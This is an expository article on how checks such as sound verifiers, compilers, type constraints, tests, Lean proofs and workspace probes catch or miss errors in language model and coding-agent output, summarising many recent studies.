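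In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared self-review with a *sound verifier*, a program that accepts a solution only if it is valid. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving connected points different colours, and Blocksworld requires finding a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle as Blocksworld with the names disguised. The review loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

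| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Verifier replies only "wrong" | Verifier gives the first error | Verifier picks from 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

In graph colouring, self-review failed mostly by rejecting correct answers. In a separate test of 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, so a loop that relied on its verdict would usually discard a correct answer and continue. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

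The last column shows that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to recognise a good one. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. That fits the results for three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turn this finding into a general design called *LLM-Modulo*. The model proposes a plan and critics test it. A controller sends their objections back to the model, and the loop repeats until every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan. Language models may serve as critics of style, but not of correctness. With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, accuracy reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in a logistics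 puzzle, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. A verifier can guarantee the plans it passes, but it can't make the model propose a valid one. The guarantee also depends on the verifier's description of the puzzle being correct, and a mistake there would go unnoticed.

### What changed with reasoning models

These results come from models that wrote out little reasoning before answering. Newer *reasoning models* first write out long chains of steps, often revising them along the way. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was better at planning but still failed on harder problems and usually offered a plan even when no valid one existed.

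More recent studies find that a second look helps with some tasks and harms others. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models revise their answers without any new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 trials on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang separates two rates: *recovery*, the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *harm*, the share of right answers that it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

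change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery − *a* × harm

Llama-3.1-8B began at 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones (the harm rate). Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had few right answers to spoil. At the same rates, a model that began at 90% would lose about 14 points. For a model that begins at 95%, the recovery rate must be 19 times the harm rate to break even, so revision helps only if it very rarely spoils a right answer.

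Models can reliably correct their own answers when the task supplies an easy test. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models SAT puzzles, which involve setting variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going down the list. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of the questions in tests of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge. The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning was too broad, at least for tasks like this.

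Reasoning models may gain less from a separate review because they already do some checking as they solve a problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured how much more accurate a model's answers would be if it kept trying until a reviewer accepted one. Self-review gave the smallest improvement, and almost none for the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. Lu and colleagues also found that reasoning training made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which further limits what self-review can add.

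Phrases like these are weak evidence that any checking took place. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' written reasoning on GSM8K problems. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the planted error in place, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The models can evidently recover from an error, but their written steps don't reliably show whether they did.

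### When checking is easier than producing

The best argument for self-checking is that many problems are easier to check than to solve. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that this helps a language model. They argue that if the model is retrieving something similar from its training data, the difficulty of the problem is irrelevant. GPT-4's results on graph colouring support this argument, since a few lines of code can check a colouring.

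*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can teach a model to check answers it cannot generate. The experiment used *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, it ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it could not generate a single correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

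This is possible because the ranking uses relative changes in probability. A route's score is proportional to ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model gives the route and π₀ is its probability before training. Suppose training raises a valid route's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves an invalid route's probability unchanged. The valid route has a clearly higher score, but the model will still almost never write it.

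In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to judge their own mathematics solutions, then tested them as judges of another model's work. The smallest model's score rose from 45.6% to 62.3% with this self-verification training, but only to 46.0% with problem-solving training. For the largest model, problem-solving training worked almost as well (68.8%) as self-verification training (69.5%). Self-verification training also improved the models' own solutions about as much as problem-solving training did, and the largest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens.

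Both experiments depended on correctness labels. Chen and colleagues used a program that compared each solution with a reference answer, and Razin and colleagues used routes already sorted into valid and invalid. The models needed this outside source of truth only during training, because the rules of arithmetic and of Hamiltonian cycles do not change. The same reasoning does not apply to a package registry, whose contents do change.

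### Recognising facts

Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it, so self-review should help less with factual claims. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tests of knowledge than on mathematics and logic. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that most models could not improve themselves at all on information-retrieval tasks.

Facts that a model has half learned are a partial exception. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With too little training data, they could do neither. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real records, doing best on heavily covered share prices and worst on old lottery numbers.

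After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer to an open question but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A coding agent could well make the same mistake with a renamed library function and approve an import that no longer works.

### Agreement among several models

Comparing answers from several models falls between self-review and an external check. It can work well when the models make different mistakes. Checking for agreement filters out many invented citations, for example, but some invented package names appear in the output of every model tested.

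Agreement among a model's answers is also a poor guide to how likely they are to be right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, each set to a single graduate-level science question. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets.

Different models also make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) finds that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others, 36 models chose the same wrong option. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these, in which case the models were right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors, so a panel of models may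 become less diverse as models improve.

The evidence is mixed for the common advice to choose a reviewer from a different developer. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers from another model family improved results the most. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates varied so much that picking an accurate reviewer mattered more than picking an unrelated one.

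Debate between models adds little. When Huang and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

### Which errors a model can find

A model is most likely to find an error when the text already contains everything needed to expose it. The weather service's agent might notice that its comment allows gaps of six hours while its code allows five, or that it divided by 24 after dropping three readings. Having the evidence isn't always enough, as the results on reading questions show, but a model can check for these slips with a definite step-by-step test.

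Contradictions in a model's answers can also expose errors without outside information. Gorbett and colleagues ask about a claim and its opposite separately, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Checking for contradictions reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because the answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

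An invented reference is often internally consistent. The agent can claim that `seriesmend` is on the registry and deny that it is missing, but further reasoning won't reveal what the registry contains. A reviewing model that looked the name up would be running an external check.

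## Compilers, type checkers, tests and proofs

Programmers relied on external checks long before language models, because people also write code that looks right and fails. A *build-time check* examines a program before anyone uses it. The weather service could apply four kinds of check to its agent's repair. The table orders them by how much a pass establishes and gives, for each, a faulty repair that would still pass.

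| Check | What passing establishes | A faulty repair that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text obeys the language's grammar | It imports `fill_missing` from a module that has no such function |
| Type-checking | Every name exists, and every operation receives a suitable kind of value | It divides the day's total by 24 when only 21 readings arrived |
| Testing | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | It handles a one-hour gap but fails on a five-hour gap, which no test includes |
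| Machine-checked proof | The program satisfies a formal statement for every input | It returns the day's lowest reading, and the statement only requires a value between the lowest and the highest |

A *parser* works out the structure of a program from its text. It detects a missing bracket but doesn't check what names refer to. A *type checker* tracks what kind of value each name holds, such as a number or a piece of text, and checks that every operation receives a kind it accepts. In many languages the compiler does this while translating the program into a form the machine can run, so a program with a type error doesn't compile. In Python, type checking is optional, and a program with type errors can still pass its tests.

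### Feeding the errors back to the model

The simplest way to combine a compiler with a language model is a loop. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested one on 699 tasks in the language C:

1. The model writes a program from a description of the task.
2. The compiler gcc tries to compile it.
3. If gcc reports errors, the harness sends the program and the error messages back to the model and asks for a corrected version.
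4. The loop ends when a program compiles or after five rounds.

The experiments used 16 models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. On a single attempt, the share of programs that compiled ranged from 2.9% to 92.0% across the models. The loop raised that share by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. On the tasks where the loop helped, syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references, where a program uses something it never defines, by 87%.

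An error message gives the model information that it could not get by rereading its code, but the message can mislead. For example, if a model replies with an explanation and no code, gcc reports a syntax error even though the problem is that there is no program to compile.

The loop also stops too early to ensure a working program, since even a program that does nothing and exits would end it in the first round. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the feedback fixed errors without changing the programs' meaning, but they measured this by scoring each program's similarity to a reference solution. They did not run the programs on test inputs, so the experiment did not measure how many of the newly compiling programs worked.

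### Blocking type errors during generation

Constrained decoding prevents errors that a loop would have to repair. The obstacle is that an unfinished program is almost never a valid one, so an ordinary compiler would reject nearly every intermediate step. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* gets round this by asking whether the text so far could still become a valid program. If *L* is the set of valid programs, its *prefix language* *L*ᵖ is the set of all beginnings of valid programs:

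*L*ᵖ = { *s* : some continuation *s*′ makes *s* followed by *s*′ a member of *L* }

A *completion engine* is software that decides whether a given text belongs to *L*ᵖ. Generation then works as follows, where *s* is the program so far:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
2. The software draws a token *t* at random according to those probabilities.
3. If *t* is the marker that ends the output, the software stops, provided that *s* is already a complete valid program.
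4. If *t* is any other token, the completion engine tests *s* followed by *t*. If the result is in *L*ᵖ, the software appends *t* and returns to step 1.
5. If *t* fails its test, the software sets its probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.

The redrawing can't go on forever. Because *s* is always the beginning of some valid program, and the model's vocabulary includes every common single character, at least one token will pass. Unless the run hits a time limit, the final program is valid, because the text starts in *L*ᵖ, every step keeps it there, and the software otherwise stops only at a complete member of *L*.

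The paper's example is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The model is writing a function that should decide whether a piece of text represents an integer. The function has converted the text to a number called `num`, and the model has written as far as `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` expects a string, so the model has to convert `num` back into text.

| Next characters | Effect | Syntax rules alone | Type rules |
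|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the statement inside an open bracket | reject | reject |
| `ber` | Turns the name into `number`, which the program never declared | accept | reject |
| `()` | Calls `num` as if it were a function | accept | reject |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs a string | accept | reject |
| `.toString()` | Converts `num` to a string first | accept | accept |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With type constraints it chose `.toString()`.

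Before accepting that last option, the engine must check that a string is still reachable from `num`. It does this by searching a graph of types connected by operations. Accessing `.toString` leads from "number" to "a function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string".

The accepted program can still be wrong. If the model finishes the line by checking whether the result of `parseInt` equals `num`, the function passes the type checker but treats an empty string as an integer, because JavaScript converts an empty string to 0. The rejected option would have behaved the same when run, because JavaScript converts the number to a string automatically there, so in this case the constraint only removes a compile error.

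### Why correctness rose so little

The same paper tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on two collections of short programming exercises. HumanEval had 159 problems, which each model attempted four times, and MBPP had 384. Because the prototype covers only part of TypeScript, the experiment imitated full coverage by keeping every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerating the rest with constraints.

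On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so syntax constraints could remove only 9.0% of compile errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP, even if they worked perfectly. Type constraints removed 74.8% and 56.0%. (The paper's per-model results average 75.3% and 52.1%.) But type constraints raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, whether models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from Python.

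The two gains differ because most of the wrong programs already compiled without the constraint. Gemma 2 27B wrote 636 programs for HumanEval, of which only 15 failed to compile but about 194 failed their tests. If all 15 had become correct, the model's score would have risen from 69.5% to 71.9%. It rose to 71.2%. Across the two collections, 26 of this model's programs compiled only with the constraint, and only 17 of those were correct.

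Constraints helped much more when the models had to repair programs that did not compile, raising the number of correct results by 37.0%. Every program in that task started with an error that the type checker could detect. Constraints also increased the median time per program by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Little of the added time came from redrawing tokens, since the smallest model's first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

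### How often current models fail to compile

Those models are old and small. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 417 tasks from 30 software projects for graphics processors, where one change can involve several programming languages and build systems. Each model worked as a coding agent that could build and run its code before submitting it.

| Agent | Repairs that compiled | Repairs that passed the tests |
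|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 100.0% | 58.3% |

Retrying doesn't explain the perfect compile rates. In a separate trial, the models received the files that needed changing and had to write the repair in one pass, with no compiler. Every repair from GPT-6-Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compiled, but only 49.2% of GPT-6-Astra's and 24.3% of DeepSeek's passed the tests. DeepSeek's pass rate more than doubled when it worked as an agent, although its compile rate was already 100%. Running code and exploring the rest of the project evidently helped with errors that a compiler cannot detect.

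Compile errors are more common in specialised languages. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) examines 6,020 attempts by five models to write programs for the controllers that run industrial machinery. Of these, 8.65% failed to compile or build, 12.39% ran but behaved wrongly, and 76.41% passed. The models include GPT-5.5 but also older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the best current models might well do better.

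Build errors also account for a shrinking share of failures on long tasks. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade software from one version to the next, build errors made up 25 of Claude Opus 4.6's 162 failures and 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 bug fixes that coding agents submitted to real projects. Build failures rarely kept a fix from being merged. The most common obstacles were failed tests and other submissions that had already solved the problem.

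Running a compiler takes so little compute that it is still worth doing. But when a leading model writes in a common language, successful compilation is now weak evidence that the code works.

### What tests miss

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take bugs that developers have fixed, hide the tests that came with the fix, and run them on the agent's repair. Benchmark builders commonly confirm that these tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' version. This shows that the tests detect the original bug, but they may still miss some faulty repairs.

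*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function, `PolyFit`, that must handle missing data. The test covered only the case where both *x* and *y* had missing values, and an incorrect repair by IBM's agent SWE-1.0 passed.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in such tests. A *coverage gap* means the tests never run some of the code that the repair affects. A *semantic blind spot* means the tests run the code but accept a result that only looks right. The method looks for coverage gaps by tracing which code a repair affects and generating tests that run it. For blind spots, it generates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them.

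Several audits have applied stronger tests to repairs that had already passed. *UTBoost* (2025) reports results on two versions of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, gives the counts for *SWE-ABS*. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) audited repairs by Claude Opus 4.8. It used language models to search for inputs on which a repair failed but the developers' own fix succeeded.

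| Audit | Repairs that had passed | Repairs that the audit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 425 | 134 (31.5%) |

The percentages measure different things. *UTBoost* counts only repairs for tasks whose tests it had already found to be weak, so its figures overstate the problem for the whole benchmark. Ma and colleagues' result is a drop from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks. They describe this as 26.8% of the passing repairs, but it is nearly a third of them. Their standard is also strict, so the audit could reject a reasonable repair if the bug report didn't specify how to handle a case and the agent handled it differently from the developers.

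Tests can also reject correct repairs. If the weather service's tests required a helper function named `interpolate_gap`, they would fail a correct repair that used another name. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the developers' fix, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. The number of correct repairs that those tests would have rejected is unknown. The same review reports that OpenAI audited existing benchmark tests and found some that required a particular implementation, or features that the bug report never mentioned.

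Adding tests therefore reduces false accepts at the risk of more false rejects, especially when the tests come from a single correct solution.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas tests cover only finitely many. Someone writes a *formal specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program does it. A proof checker confirms each step.

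Ma and colleagues built specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the chart's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification makes two demands on the rectangle that bounds the chart:

- every point lies inside it;
- each of its four sides touches a point.

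If the specification omitted the second requirement, the proof checker would accept a program that always returned an enormous rectangle, even though the histogram would be tiny in the middle of a mostly empty chart.

Mathematicians use the same technology to check proofs. In *Lean*, a programming language and proof checker, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A core program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, and a command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A finished proof should need no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

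An untrustworthy author could try to deceive readers about what a proof proves. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For both, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file and that the tool *comparator* then check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The kernel can also have bugs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the repair of one that let a malicious program prove anything.

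### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

No checker can compare the formal statement with what its author had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that omits "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to be well-formed.

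Nobody could prove this false version, so a mistake of this kind usually becomes obvious. But Lean would accept a one-line proof of the version's negation, and a reader who looked only at the name, `FermatsLastTheorem`, would conclude that a computer had disproved the theorem.

A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the one a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with such code on Xena, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents an argument for Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the check covered the whole paper.

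### Fermat's Last Theorem

The length of a proof hardly affects how hard its statement is to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces its final statement, which is four short lines, including the conditions that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0. A person can check those lines in a minute and rely on Lean to check the proof. A tool called Comparator also confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

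The platform that coordinated the agents checked each theorem separately, assuming that any other theorems used in its proof were true. Two false theorems could therefore each pass by relying on the other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a final recheck that dealt with this problem. The recheck recompiled everything from source, matched every proof to its statement, and confirmed that no unexpected axioms had entered and no dependencies were circular.

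The agents also reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. Such a mistake could have wasted a lot of effort without affecting the result, because a sound checker rejects any proof of a false lemma.

Lean does not check whether the intermediate theorems match the published ones. Asher used AI agents to compare some of them with their source papers and found that several are narrower or use different definitions. None of the differences revealed an error in Lean or in the literature. The project proves Fermat's Last Theorem but does not certify every result in the papers it follows.

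### The classification of finite simple groups

A *group* is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is the theorem that lists them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

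The translation exposed errors because Lean requires a proof of every step, including those a human reader would take on trust. If an article omits a condition, a later step that depends on it will fail. Most of the errors Axiom found were minor omissions of this kind, misprints or mistakes in tables. Another 34 were more serious, and the largest concerned a key result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a fault in a published argument for the theorem and proves the theorem another way. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) summarises the outcome by saying that the theorem is true although the proof was wrong.

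The statement of this theorem is much harder to check than Fermat's. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups that belong to no regular family. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

That argument is good for some mistakes and weak for others. If the definition of the Monster, the largest of the 26, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. If the definition instead covered other groups as well as the Monster, the claim would still be true and provable, but it would be weaker than the theorem mathematicians have in mind, and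 only someone who read the definition would notice.

### The specification gap

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a check tests and what the user wanted. A stronger check does not necessarily narrow it. Ma and colleagues point out that nobody can formally prove that a specification matches an intention, because the intention exists only in ordinary language. Their own proofs also assume that each repair's translation into a verification language matches the Python original, and that the existing functions the repair calls behave as expected. Ma and colleagues could test these two assumptions but not prove them.

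Their experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much the specification matters. Working alone, the model resolved 85.0% of the tasks. When it had to write its own formal specification first and verify its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification system. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. About three points of that gain probably came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2%.

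The model's own specifications were usually accurate but incomplete. A panel of language models approved 56% of them on average, and the most common fault, in 42.5%, was leaving out part of the code that the bug report concerned. For the weather service, a specification might define how to fill a gap but omit the function that calculates the daily average. The agent could then prove that its gap-filling was correct while the average stayed wrong. The panel's verdicts are not proofs, but they tracked whether the model resolved the task. The panel rejected 92.3% of the specifications from unresolved tasks and 50.5% of those from resolved tasks.

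A specification in careful English was no substitute for a formal one. With the English specification, the model passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of the tasks, slightly more than with a formal specification. But only 80.0% of its repairs also survived the search for inputs on which they differed from the developers' fix. With formal specifications, requiring a verified program lowered the average score by less than one point. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored the two groups by different methods.

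These checks can't verify everything in the weather service's repair. A compiler ignores comments, so the invented paper cited for the six-hour rule would not cause an error. The rule itself is a claim about the weather. An engineer could prove that a straight line stays within half a degree of the true temperature for six hours, but only by assuming a limit on how sharply temperatures rise and fall, and that limit would have to come from measurements.

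## Checking files, modules and tool calls before an agent acts

A coding agent makes many *tool calls*, such as opening files, replacing lines and running commands, before it has a program for a compiler to check. Each call refers to things that have to exist. Because the harness carries out the calls, it can first check that those things exist.

### How an agent comes to name something missing

An agent can name a file it has never opened because its model memorized details of the project during training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models fragments of bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, without access to the code. Each model gave details that were not in the prompt, such as the name of the affected file or the logic of the fix, on more than 65% of the tasks.

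The researchers then disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions, classes and variables, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with renaming causing the largest drop. On bugs newer than the models, agents took more steps in the disguised projects, but their success rate did not fall. This suggests that the agents had partly relied on remembered names for the older bugs.

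Such memories don't help with the weather service's private code, so the agent has to rely on convention. Shan and colleagues give the line `from dvc import DVC` as one example. It is a reasonable guess, because the web framework Flask has a class called `Flask`, but the `dvc` package has no class called `DVC`.

An agent can also be wrong about a file it has already read, especially if the file has changed since. In *AgentLens* (2026), 11 of 32 reviewed coding sessions contained unstable edits. The typical causes were speculative changes, outdated copies of the text, and names that did not exist.

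### The simplest checks in a harness

The simplest check is to refuse a call whose target is missing. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who connect Claude to a file editor, recommends returning "File not found" when the model tries to view or change a file that doesn't exist. To edit a file, the model supplies a path, the old text and the new text. The guide's sample code counts how often the old text occurs:

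- If the old text doesn't occur, the harness changes nothing and returns an error.
- If it occurs more than once, the harness changes nothing and reports the number of matches.
- If it occurs exactly once, the harness replaces it.

The old text has to match the file exactly, including spaces, so an agent can't replace a passage it has misremembered. This also causes some false rejects. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lists differences in formatting and spacing, along with text that occurs more than once, as typical reasons for failed edits. The check doesn't cover the new text, so an edit that adds `from station.readings import fill_missing` will pass as long as the line it replaces is in the file.

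In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must always read a file before editing it. Newer models can usually edit an unread file if they have permission to read it, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. This seems fairly safe for edits, because the text being replaced must still match the file. But newer models can also overwrite a whole file without reading it, and the harness then has no old text to check against the file.

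### Error messages as feedback

When a call fails, the harness passes the error message to the model, which can often use it to correct the mistake. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how they handle failed calls in the coding tool Cursor. They treat an attempt to read a missing file as an expected error and raise an alarm only when such errors become unusually frequent. Even after the model corrects its mistake, the failed call stays in its context, where it uses up tokens and can make later decisions worse.

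Agents recover from errors much more often when the error message is specific. *LH-Bench* (2026) examines 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into working code. The agents recovered from 70.3% of 590 errors. Their recovery rate was over 85% for specific messages, such as a compiler's report of a syntax or type error, but only 17% for ambiguous signals about configuration. A language model identified the errors and recoveries, so these figures are approximate.

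Many serious mistakes produce no error message until it is too late to recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. Half of the runs had made the mistake that decided their outcome by step 7, and half had passed the point after which no recovery was observed by about step 12. It took until about step 16 for half of them to show any outward sign of trouble. A missing file is easier to detect, because the error appears as soon as the agent tries to open it.

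### Defining a hallucinated tool call

Shan and colleagues state their definition of a hallucinated tool call formally. Let *s* be the state of the workspace just before an action, including its files, current folder, installed packages and the names that each module offers. Let *a* be the proposed action. Its *predicates*, φ(*a*), are the statements about the workspace that it assumes to be true. A *probe*, ψ(*p*, *s*), looks up whether predicate *p* is true in state *s*. The false assumptions then form the set

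*H*(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false }

and the tool call is hallucinated if this set has at least one member.

Suppose the weather service's agent runs a script that contains `from station.readings import fill_missing`. The script assumes that Python can import the module `station.readings` and that the module defines `fill_missing`. If the module exists but doesn't define `fill_missing`, *H* contains only the second assumption.

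Under this definition, whether an action counts as a hallucination depends on the workspace, not on how the agent chose it. A guess that turns out to be right is not a hallucination, but a deliberate test of whether a module is available counts as one if the module is missing.

*Prefix Executability* (2026) applies a similar condition to sequences of calls. Each call must be possible in the state the earlier calls left, so a script the agent creates at step 3 counts as present at step 4.

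### StateMirror on one command

StateMirror, the detector that Shan and colleagues built, sits between the agent and the workspace. In one run, an agent was fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. At step 17 it tried to run tests through `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`, which does not exist. StateMirror handles such a command in four stages:

1. It *normalises* the command into a standard record that contains the type of action, the current folder, the shell command and any Python code the command would run.
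2. It *extracts* the predicates. Running a file requires the file to exist, so one predicate is `file_exists` for that path.
3. It *probes* the workspace by working out the full path and looking for a file there. The probe only reads, so it can't change anything.
4. It *reports* that the predicate is false. The harness blocks the command and sends the agent a warning that identifies the missing file.

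The agent then looked through Django's tests, found the correct program for running them, `tests/runtests.py`, and went on to fix the bug.

Earlier in the same run, at step 7, the agent ran its own script, `reproduce.py`, which existed but imported a nonexistent package called `repro_app`. Looking up only the file named in the command would have missed this error. StateMirror parses such scripts during normalisation to find their imports, so it blocked this command too.

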